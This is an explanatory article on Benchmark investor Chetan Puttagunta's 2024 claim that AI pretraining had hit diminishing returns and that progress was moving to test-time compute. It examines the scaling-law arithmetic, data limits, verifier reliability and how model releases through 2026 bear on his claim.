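# Chetan Puttagunta on whether AI scaling is hitting a wall

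## Who Chetan Puttagunta is and what the scaling debate was about

Chetan Puttagunta is an American venture capitalist and a general partner at Benchmark, a San Francisco firm that invests in early-stage companies. On 6 December 2024, as a guest on the investing podcast Invest Like the Best, he argued that AI developers were no longer getting the gains they had come to expect from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. He said progress was moving to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers a question. He also argued that freely downloadable models let teams of two to five people reach the frontier for very little money. About four weeks earlier, reporters had begun to write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their newest models. The interview was part of the debate that followed over whether AI had "hit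 a wall".

Puttagunta was born in Hyderabad in 1986 and earned a degree in electrical engineering at Stanford. He worked as a technology banker at Houlihan Lokey and in the buyout group of H.I.G. Capital, then joined New Enterprise Associates (NEA), a large venture capital firm, in 2011, according to KANDO's profile, *Mr Chetan Puttagunta*. His first investment, he said on the podcast Acquired, was in MongoDB, which makes database software. He also backed MuleSoft, whose software connects a company's applications to one another, and Elastic, which makes search software. MongoDB and MuleSoft both went public in 2017, and Salesforce bought MuleSoft the next year for about $6.5 billion.

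Benchmark hired him in July 2018, when he was 32. In the announcement, Above the Crowd's *Benchmark's Newest General Partner Chetan Puttagunta* (2018), his new partners wrote that he had found Elastic by downloading its product and using it. All three companies grew out of open-source software, which anyone can download and adapt, and six years later he described downloadable AI models in much the same terms. His recent investments are mostly in AI. A 2026 speaker biography from the conference RAISE Summit lists him on the boards of Legora (software for lawyers), LangChain (tools for building on language models), Reducto (document processing) and Starcloud (data centres in space). It also lists investments in the coding tool Cursor and the AI agent company Manus.

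Puttagunta is an investor with a stake in the answer. In the interview text published by the brokerage platform Longport, he said Benchmark's fund was about $500 million, which is too small to pay for billion-dollar training runs. The fund would benefit from a pause in pretraining that let small teams compete, and he told the host he hoped the stability would last. The interview contains no developed position on AI safety. When discussing superintelligence, Puttagunta spoke of protein folding, mathematical proofs and simulated black holes. The other guest brought up machines that improve themselves, mainly as something a group of people were eager to believe in.

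### Pretraining, the scaling law and test-time compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Researchers measure the model's remaining prediction error as the "loss", which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text.

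The scaling law is an observed regularity in how this loss falls as developers use more computation, more text and more parameters. For computation, one can write it as

L = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the amount of compute. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model. The term a·C^(−b) is the reducible error, and b determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to real training runs.

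Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left, and so on:

| Compute | Reducible error | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | – |
| 10× | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100× | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000× | 70.8 | 8.6 |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the error by less. Halving the reducible error at this rate takes about a million times the compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that the cost of training a leading model would rise from $100 million to $100 billion in the coming years. If compute grew in proportion to that spending, the thousandfold increase would remove 29% of the reducible error in this example.

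The law therefore predicts shrinking absolute gains even when it holds perfectly, so a disappointing new model is not in itself evidence that the law has failed. Evidence of failure would be a model whose loss came out above the curve. Puttagunta summarized the law more loosely on the podcast, saying in substance that ten times the compute brings a step up in performance and intelligence. The equation describes a smooth curve, and the public saw steps because the labs released models that were far apart in scale. The equation also covers only prediction error, and nobody has a reliable formula for turning that into a measure of intelligence. Modest Proposal, the podcast's other guest, said that people knew the next big model's loss would be lower but could not say what the model would be able to do.

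It was unclear from the start how far the curve would extend. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* (2024), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the ranges researchers had tested. The 2020 paper that made the scaling law famous covered models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The "Chinchilla" paper of 2022 went up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Neither paper offered a theory of why the pattern appears or settled whether it would continue at larger scales.

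The Chinchilla paper also shows why data matters so much to this debate. It found that the best use of four times the compute is to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. By the same rule, ten times the compute requires roughly 3.2 times the text, and a thousand times the compute requires about 32 times. The smooth curve depends on having this text. Puttagunta thought the labs were running out of good text, which can make a lab fall short of the curve even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

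Developers can increase test-time compute instead of making a model larger. This means letting the model do more work on each question, for example by producing several possible answers, judging them and choosing the best. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model built around this idea, in the autumn of 2024. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, often illustrated the size of the effect with his earlier research on poker, where letting a bot think for 20 seconds over a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game with clear winners, so the figure does not apply to language models. Fortune (2025) quoted Brown calling o1 "a new scaling paradigm" that OpenAI was still early in scaling.

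### The reports of November 2024

The argument became public on 9 November 2024, when Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that the models underneath ChatGPT and its rivals seemed to be improving more slowly. Their main example was Orion, OpenAI's next large model. The journalist Garrison Lovely's Obsolete Newsletter quotes the central passages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used or tested the finished model said it beat its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language but possibly no better at coding, and it might cost more to run. Employees and researchers attributed the slowdown to a shortage of good data. OpenAI had filled the gap partly with synthetic data, which is text written by earlier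 models, and Orion had turned out too similar to those models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), OpenAI had set up a "foundations team" to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

Reuters followed on 11 November with a report by Hu and Tong (2024), *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, which had a named source. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year to start Safe Superintelligence, told them that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase, but they quote him directly calling the 2010s the age of scaling and saying that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". His opinion counted for a lot because he had been among the earliest and most influential believers in scale. He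 also had something to gain, as The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out, because his new company had much less money than its competitors and would do better if money mattered less. Three anonymous sources told Hu and Tong of delays and disappointing results at the major labs trying to outdo GPT-4, by then nearly two years old. Some of the trouble was practical, since a training run ties up hundreds of chips for months, hardware breaks, power is short, and researchers may not learn how good the model is until the end.

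The same week, Bloomberg reported similar problems at three companies in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (Metz, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2024; republished by NDTV). According to the report, as of late summer OpenAI's Orion had fallen short on coding questions it hadn't been trained on, partly because there was too little code to train on. An upcoming version of Google's Gemini was below internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus scored better than the older version, but by less than its size and cost should have produced. Anthropic had removed the words "coming soon" for that model from its website, which a spokesperson called a marketing decision.

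These accounts are consistent and come from several people at rival companies, so they are hard to dismiss, but they support a narrower claim than the headlines did. In every case the complaint is that a model improved less than its makers had hoped for the money. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg printed a measured loss or a comparison with a predicted curve, so a reader could not tell whether the scaling law had broken, the labs had run short of data, or the law still held but the predicted improvements were no longer worth the money.

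Altman replied on X on 14 November with a post that read, in full, "there is no wall" (O'Toole, 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*). He gave no evidence. On an earnings call that month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that pretraining scaling "is intact and it's continuing", according to Computer Weekly, though he added that it was an empirical law and not a physical one. Both men had a commercial interest in scaling continuing. Amodei was more careful in a podcast interview that Bloomberg quoted. He called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain. He also said the industry could run out of data.

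Investors' views on scaling did not always match their financial interests. *AI is hitting a wall just as the hype around it reaches the stratosphere* (2024) reports that Marc Andreessen, whose firm had put large sums into AI labs, said on a podcast that the available models were "kind of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had also invested in the labs, told Hu and Tong that the industry would move from massive pretraining clusters towards "inference clouds", data centres spread out to serve models in use. Puttagunta took a similar position three weeks later.

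### The podcast

Puttagunta's conversation with Patrick O'Shaughnessy is episode 400 of O'Shaughnessy's podcast Invest Like the Best, titled *Capital, Compute & AI Scaling*. The second guest, Modest Proposal, is an anonymous investor who manages a large pool of money in public markets. Both were regulars on the show but had never appeared together. O'Shaughnessy introduced the episode by saying that listeners might be witnessing "a pivotal shift in AI development". The conversation lasted more than an hour and a half. Puttagunta mostly discussed the models and start-ups, while Modest Proposal focused on the large listed companies and their spending on data centres.

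Puttagunta opened by saying there was now a general consensus that all the labs had seen pretraining level off, citing press coverage and public statements by the labs' leaders. It was fair to cite the press coverage, but not the leaders, since Altman had just denied a plateau and Amodei had said he was betting against one. Of the prominent figures in the November coverage, only Sutskever had publicly said that pretraining had leveled off. Puttagunta may well have had better information from founders and researchers he knew, but he did not cite any on this point.

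The official transcript of the conversation is behind a login on the show's website. Longport's text is complete enough to follow the whole argument, but it is a translation back into English and has no speaker labels. In it, cloud giants become "super giants", a verifier (the program that judges candidate answers) becomes a "validator", and Puttagunta seems to appear twice as "Jason" and once as "Chip". The text is a good guide to his arguments, but not to his exact words. Some passages are plainly his, because O'Shaughnessy addresses him by name or the speaker talks about Benchmark's own investments. In a few others, either guest could be talking.

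## The claim that pretraining had levelled off

Puttagunta made his case in his first answer on the podcast, and LongPort's *In the past six to eight weeks, the investment logic of AI* reproduces almost all of it. He said that every tenfold increase in pretraining compute had brought a step up in what models could do, but that the labs had nearly used up human-written text. Niche and private collections remained, but they were too small to add another order of magnitude. Developers had wondered since 2022 whether text written by models could fill the gap, and he said it had not, because the labs were struggling to train on it. As a result, he said, all the labs were seeing their gains from pretraining flatten.

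Puttagunta thought people had observed the flattening, and he explained it by a shortage of text. There were other possible explanations, such as a shortage of chips. In that case the flattening would end when the new data centres opened, whereas if the labs were short of text, more chips wouldn't help until someone found more text. Puttagunta didn't compare the two. Modest Proposal added that Anthropic had just raised $4 billion, which was far too little for the next rounds of pretraining, and he took this as a sign that pretraining wasn't scaling well. This was weak evidence, since companies raise money in stages.

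Puttagunta made the claim tentatively, saying that nobody could be certain the labs wouldn't return to scaling up pretraining and that the whole picture might change within weeks. When O'Shaughnessy asked what result in the next six months would most surprise his guests, Puttagunta named a breakthrough in synthetic data. He said it would bring billion-dollar and ten-billion-dollar training clusters back into consideration, and people would start talking about a hundred-billion-dollar one. He also said that the labs had exhausted text but were far from exhausting video and audio, and that nobody yet knew what models could do with them. Modest Proposal pointed out that Llama 4 and Grok 3 were training on the largest clusters ever built, so everything the two guests were saying might be wrong in three months.

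### What "hitting a wall" can mean

The philosopher Toby Ord separates three questions that people often treat as one when they discuss a wall: whether the scaling law still holds, how quickly labs are increasing pretraining compute, and how much practical value each further tenfold increase brings.

Writing almost three years after GPT-4 came out, Ord thinks the scaling law may well hold without even a kink. But he estimates that pretraining compute for frontier models is growing less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold, and he thinks each tenfold increase has become less valuable. One possible reason is that the labs had already trained on all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add. Overall, he estimates that scaling up pretraining contributes roughly half as much to AI progress as it did in the years before GPT-4. He leaves open whether the decline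 is temporary.

Puttagunta's premises mainly support the claim about practical value. A shortage of good text is a reason to expect smaller returns, and the press reports of November 2024 described them. His premises don't settle whether the scaling law itself still held. His own evidence suggested that compute was still growing. He noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said Llama 4 was training on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, then Nvidia's standard AI chip. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point that December in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Clark called the wall real "in a very narrow sense", since larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he thought the broader claim was false because labs could now also scale test-time compute.

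People who doubted the wall also argued that nobody had properly tested whether more scale would help. Until 2024 there was probably no training cluster with more than about 30,000 H100s. A cluster of that size performs about 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute) in four months. The models in use in 2023 and 2024 therefore had at most about five times the compute of the original GPT-4, which is less than one of Puttagunta's tenfold steps. OpenAI's Orion was larger, but a single disappointing run can have many causes, and the doubters wanted to wait until several labs had tried and failed. This was a good objection. It doesn't explain away the disappointments at Google and Anthropic, but it means Puttagunta was inferring a plateau from very little additional scale.

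### Whether the text was running out

A week after the podcast, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS research conference that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. In 2023 and early 2024, most people had thought there was enough untapped data for at least one more generation of scaling beyond GPT-4, and probably two, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*.

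By raw token count, Puttagunta overstated the shortage of text. One estimate puts the unused tokens on the indexed web at about 30 times what a GPT-4-class model needed for pretraining. But much of that text is of poor quality, and the labs' difficulties suggest that they lacked good text.

How much text a lab needs depends on its compute. Vladimir Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimated this for each year's largest models. Training compute is roughly

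C = 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token and D is the number of tokens. If efficient training takes r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and rearranging gives

D = √(r·C/6)

Nesov uses r = 120 for recent frontier models, triple the ratio of about 40 in Meta's report on Llama 3, because the newest models use only about an eighth of their parameters on any one token and such models need more data. For a 2026 model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the formula gives about 160 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes the world has up to 200 trillion unique tokens worth training on.

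| Model year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Share of 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 20 trillion | 10% |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 64 trillion | 32% |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 110 trillion | 55% |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 160 trillion | 80% |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 350 trillion | 175% |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 900 trillion | 450% |

(For 2028 Nesov assumes models that use a still smaller share of their parameters, which raises r to 240.)

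On these numbers, the shortage begins in 2027, about three years later than Puttagunta said. But Nesov guesses that only about half of the 200 trillion tokens are text. If so, a lab training only on text would run out at roughly the scale of a 2025 model, which is much closer to what Puttagunta said and fits his remark about video and audio. These estimates all rest on one forecaster's assumptions. A commenter on Nesov's post objected that outsiders don't know how much data the labs hold, and that it could be a great deal, including images, video and code collected from users.

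The table also shows how the long trend in compute growth and Ord's slowdown can both be right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Nesov's estimates imply growth of about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2026, but only about two and a half times a year over the last two of those years.

A lab that runs short of unique text can still train a larger model by using the same text more than once. Nesov's rule of thumb is to split the shortfall between repeating the data and enlarging the model. The 2028 model, with 4.5 times too little data, would be about twice the ideal size and would be trained on all its data about twice. Nesov admits it is unclear how much of the benefit of the extra compute would remain. The experiment behind the rule used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a hundred million times less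 than a frontier run in 2026.

Synthetic data hasn't solved the problem so far, but Puttagunta may have expected it to increase the volume of training text, which few developers were trying to do. In 2024 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued that developers were instead using it to fill specific gaps, in areas such as mathematics, code and languages with little written material. Nvidia had built a model, Nemotron 340B, largely to generate synthetic data, which was meant mainly for alignment, or training a model to behave as its developers want.

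Since then some developers have started to use synthetic text to get more out of their best data. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, staff of the model developer Poolside said that they had at first put quality ahead of quantity, perhaps too much. When they scaled up, they repeated their best data so often that the model stopped gaining from it too early. To fix this, they had a model rephrase the text, which they described as a very common technique. Rephrasing gives a model more ways to learn the same material, but it adds few new facts. It is also hard to judge from published experiments how much synthetic data can help, because in many of them a larger model writes the text for a smaller one. Some of the improvement therefore comes from distillation, in which the small model acquires abilities the large one already had. A lab training the world's largest model has no larger model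 to learn from. None of this is the breakthrough that Puttagunta said would change his mind.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Estimates of its training compute range from about ten to nearly thirty times that of the original GPT-4. The reception was poor. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. OpenAI soon withdrew it, and cost may have mattered as much as ability. Nesov estimated that a model that size would have needed about five of the servers then available and would have run slowly on them, and that the larger machines that could serve it cheaply came too late.

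Llama 4 turned out to be a weak test. Meta released two smaller versions in April 2025, to a poor reception, and held back the largest, Behemoth. Meta said that Behemoth used 288 billion parameters on each token and that its training data exceeded 30 trillion tokens. The formula above puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only two or three times as much as GPT-4's.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further with Grok 4 that July. Epoch AI estimated it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then the largest known training run, though the figure covers all of Grok 4's training and not only pretraining. Evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". He suspected that Grok lacked the algorithmic improvements other labs had been working on.

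In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. This looked like the plateau Puttagunta had described, but Epoch AI's researchers gave explanations that had little to do with a shortage of text. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments, so he thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to commit them to a single run. Training models to reason was also giving comparable gains for much less money.

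Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* adds that OpenAI was under market pressure to release a model quickly. It also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

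In November 2025, people who had been close to the research still disagreed. When Google released Gemini 3, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training (the training that follows pretraining). He said the jump from the previous version was as large as any his team had seen, and that there were no walls in sight. He was claiming that pretraining had got better, which doesn't have to mean more compute, and Ord explicitly leaves that kind of progress out of his criticism of scaling. A week later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Sutskever said that the years from about 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now back in an "age of research", but with big computers. He accepted that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but didn't believe it would transform everything. The two positions are compatible,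 though, since Vinyals was describing how research had improved pretraining.

### The largest runs of 2026

You told Transformer not to expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, but one probably came about a year early. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total compute that it took around 10^27 FLOP. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to examine how much better the model was. By Anthropic's own measurements, the score rose about 8 points in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

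Greenblatt expected that larger or better pretraining accounted for much of the jump. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret. Leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of models, larger than Opus, and when Anthropic announced the next Opus model nine days later, that model was back on the old trend line. This fits Greenblatt's explanation, since it suggests that size mattered a good deal, but the smaller model may instead have come too early to benefit from the new research. Later in the year Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, calling it "the most capable model we have ever trained" in the system card (a report on a model's testing). Nesov's figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is a guess at that model's pretraining compute.

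OpenAI followed in September with GPT-6 Astra. Its training run was the company's largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI already planned to bring 400,000 online for what came next. Under Nesov's assumptions of a three-month run at 40% of the chips' peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. This estimate is rough, and some of the compute went into later stages of training. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

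So the labs did go back to scaling up pretraining once they had the chips, about sixteen months after the podcast and without any publicly known breakthrough in synthetic data. This makes a shortage of hardware look like a better explanation of the 2025 pause than a shortage of text. It is less clear that a tenfold increase in compute still improves models as much as it used to. The models of 2026 also had better algorithms and far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5, and no lab has published a comparison that separates the effects of these changes from the effect of more pretraining compute.

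The labs are still building for larger runs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months of training there would use about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, and by Nesov's arithmetic a run of that size would need several times more data than exists. Dario Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He gave security and alignment as the reasons and did not say that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

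### What Puttagunta said in 2025

Puttagunta returned to the subject in *A Conversation with Benchmark's Chetan Puttagunta*, hosted by Brijesh Jeevarathnam of the investment firm Adams Street Partners. They spoke in late summer or autumn 2025, since Puttagunta mentions that Manus had recently disclosed a $90 million revenue run rate and that xAI had just released a coding model. Jeevarathnam asked whether models would keep leapfrogging one another for years or settle on a plateau. Puttagunta answered that it was very hard to know.

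He still thought text was a limit, but he put it more cautiously, and he now described a possible pause in one kind of ability rather than a plateau across all the labs. He said the labs "may have" exhausted the human-written data on the internet. Models had perhaps already come a long way in the kind of writing that goes into memos and analysis, he said, and people would need to digest that ability before it could jump further. But models were still getting better at coding with every version.

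This is almost the reverse of what OpenAI's employees had reported about Orion a year earlier, that the much larger model was better at language but possibly no better at coding. If more pretraining had mainly improved language, then much of the steady improvement in coding that impressed Puttagunta in 2025 probably came from something other than more pretraining.

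## The claim that progress was moving to test-time compute

Puttagunta thought AI was still progressing, now through test-time compute. In Longport's text, he describes a model that examines a problem, proposes a range of possible solutions and pursues several in parallel. A verifier then checks the candidates repeatedly to find the good ones. He pictured the new scaling curve with intelligence on the vertical axis and time on a logarithmic horizontal axis. On such a curve, each equal gain in intelligence takes several times as long as the one before.

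He gave CNBC much the same account on 7 January 2025. In that interview, transcribed as GoTranscript's *AI Race*, he credited test-time reasoning for the whole advance from o1 to its successor, o3. He called the method "very powerful for coding" and said it was too early to know whether other uses would gain as much.

Researchers call the closest method best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts. A reasoning model such as o1 instead mainly writes one long chain of reasoning, in which it can detect a mistake, go back and try another approach. A long chain takes longer because its steps must run in order, while parallel attempts finish in about the time of a single attempt if there are enough chips.

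Reinforcement learning comes earlier, during training. The model tries problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use a verifier at this stage too, but the finished model can reason without one. Labs combine all these methods, so a higher score from a "reasoning model" doesn't show which of them produced it.

### When the useful solutions run out

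Puttagunta worried that a model would explore the possible solutions very quickly and soon have no useful ones left to try. Suppose each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attempts include at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
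| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts are almost certain to include a correct answer, and the next 9,900 add only about half a percentage point. If the chance is 0.1%, those extra attempts raise the probability of at least one correct answer from about 10% to nearly 100%. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts won't help. Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they come from the same model and tend to repeat its misconceptions.

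Puttagunta also said on the podcast that the underlying model has limited knowledge, and that using more compute at test time doesn't remove the limits set by its training data.

Further training, however, can give a model a small chance of success at a task where it had none. Noam Brown says in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* that test-time compute couldn't be scaled with GPT-3, even on a budget of $10 million. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has since let models do tasks that no amount of test-time compute would have made possible before. Puttagunta's limit therefore applies to a particular model, and the labs can raise it each time they train a new one.

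### When the verifier cannot tell good from bad

Generating a correct answer doesn't help unless a verifier can pick it out. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model produces 50 correct answers and 950 wrong ones. The verifier accepts the 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so only about 34% of the accepted answers are correct. With 100,000 attempts, it accepts 5,000 correct answers and 9,500 wrong ones, which is the same share. On a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the share falls to about 1%.

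Puttagunta said it was unclear whether the verifier would keep improving as compute grew. That depends largely on whether its mistakes are random. If they are, checking the 145 accepted answers a second time leaves about 10 wrong ones, and a third check leaves about one, which brings the correct share to 98%. If the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time, repeated checks won't remove them.

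A remedy that takes less compute is to choose the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. If the 50 correct answers are all 12 and the 95 wrong ones are scattered over dozens of numbers, this method picks 12. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues found that, on the same compute budget, lightweight verifiers combined with self-consistency could match or beat verifiers that write out long reasoning. Self-consistency works best when answers are short enough to compare, and it fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one.

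Software tests and proof checkers avoid much of this difficulty, which helps explain why coding and mathematics gained so much from reasoning. Theory also supports Puttagunta's emphasis on the verifier. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal*, a 2025 paper, compares two approaches to making a model better at using test-time compute. One trains the model to copy successful reasoning, and the other uses checks on its answers to guide search or reinforcement learning. The paper proves that the second approach is far better for a given budget of data and compute, and that its advantage grows with the budget.

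### What the reasoning models showed

Researchers were trading test-time compute against model size before o1 came out. *Scaling LLM Test Time Compute Optimally*, a 2024 paper, tested several ways of using test-time compute. A model could produce several complete answers and keep the best, build an answer step by step while keeping only the most promising partial answers, or revise an earlier attempt. No method was best for every problem, and choosing one based on how hard the problem was gave much better results with less compute.

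In January 2025, the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek published a paper on R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The paper describes an experimental version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. During that training, its average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Choosing the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the model to reason, though that training also taught it to write much longer chains of reasoning. Parallel attempts of the kind Puttagunta described added less.

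Toby Ord tried to measure how much each kind of compute improves performance. OpenAI had announced o1 with two charts of its AIME scores, one showing the effect of more reinforcement learning and the other the effect of more test-time compute. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but both were logarithmic and covered a roughly hundredfold increase, so Ord could compare the slopes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also includes a later chart that follows the training from o1 to o3 on another version of the test.

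| What increased | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, o1 | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that matching a hundredfold increase in test-time compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

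Ord then compares test-time compute and reinforcement learning with pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one by Jones in 2021 and one by Epoch AI, suggest that test-time compute would have to grow about a thousandfold to match the hundredfold increase in pretraining between one early GPT model and the next. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, so it would have to grow about a millionfold.

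Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because the labs had spent so little on it. In Ord's illustration, it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, so a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once a lab spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point. The labs therefore still needed expensive training after moving to reasoning, though Puttagunta's description might suggest otherwise.

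Ord also thinks that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer chains of reasoning, which cost money on every question, sometimes an absurd amount. He told 80,000 Hours that a preview version of o3 wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old child could do in a couple of minutes.

Epoch AI agreed with much of this but thought Ord had overstated the problem. His slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers, and a better training algorithm can change them a lot. In one study, at a much smaller scale, the better of two algorithms improved more than twice as fast with added compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

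Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. This is a good answer to the claim that reasoning will stay expensive, but the first users of a new ability still pay the full price. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

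The same trade-off matters for regulation, because some rules use training compute as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By the conversion Ord uses, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given a thousand times the usual test-time compute could perform like one trained with 10^26, while staying well below the threshold. Summarising his essay on the subject in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord says the shift may mean "the end of an era for AI governance". That goes further than the argument requires, since reinforcement learning is itself training and can count towards the total, and the largest runs of 2026 were far above the threshold. The rule is weakest when someone can afford to run a smaller model at great length.

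### Long tasks and 10,000 agents

The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

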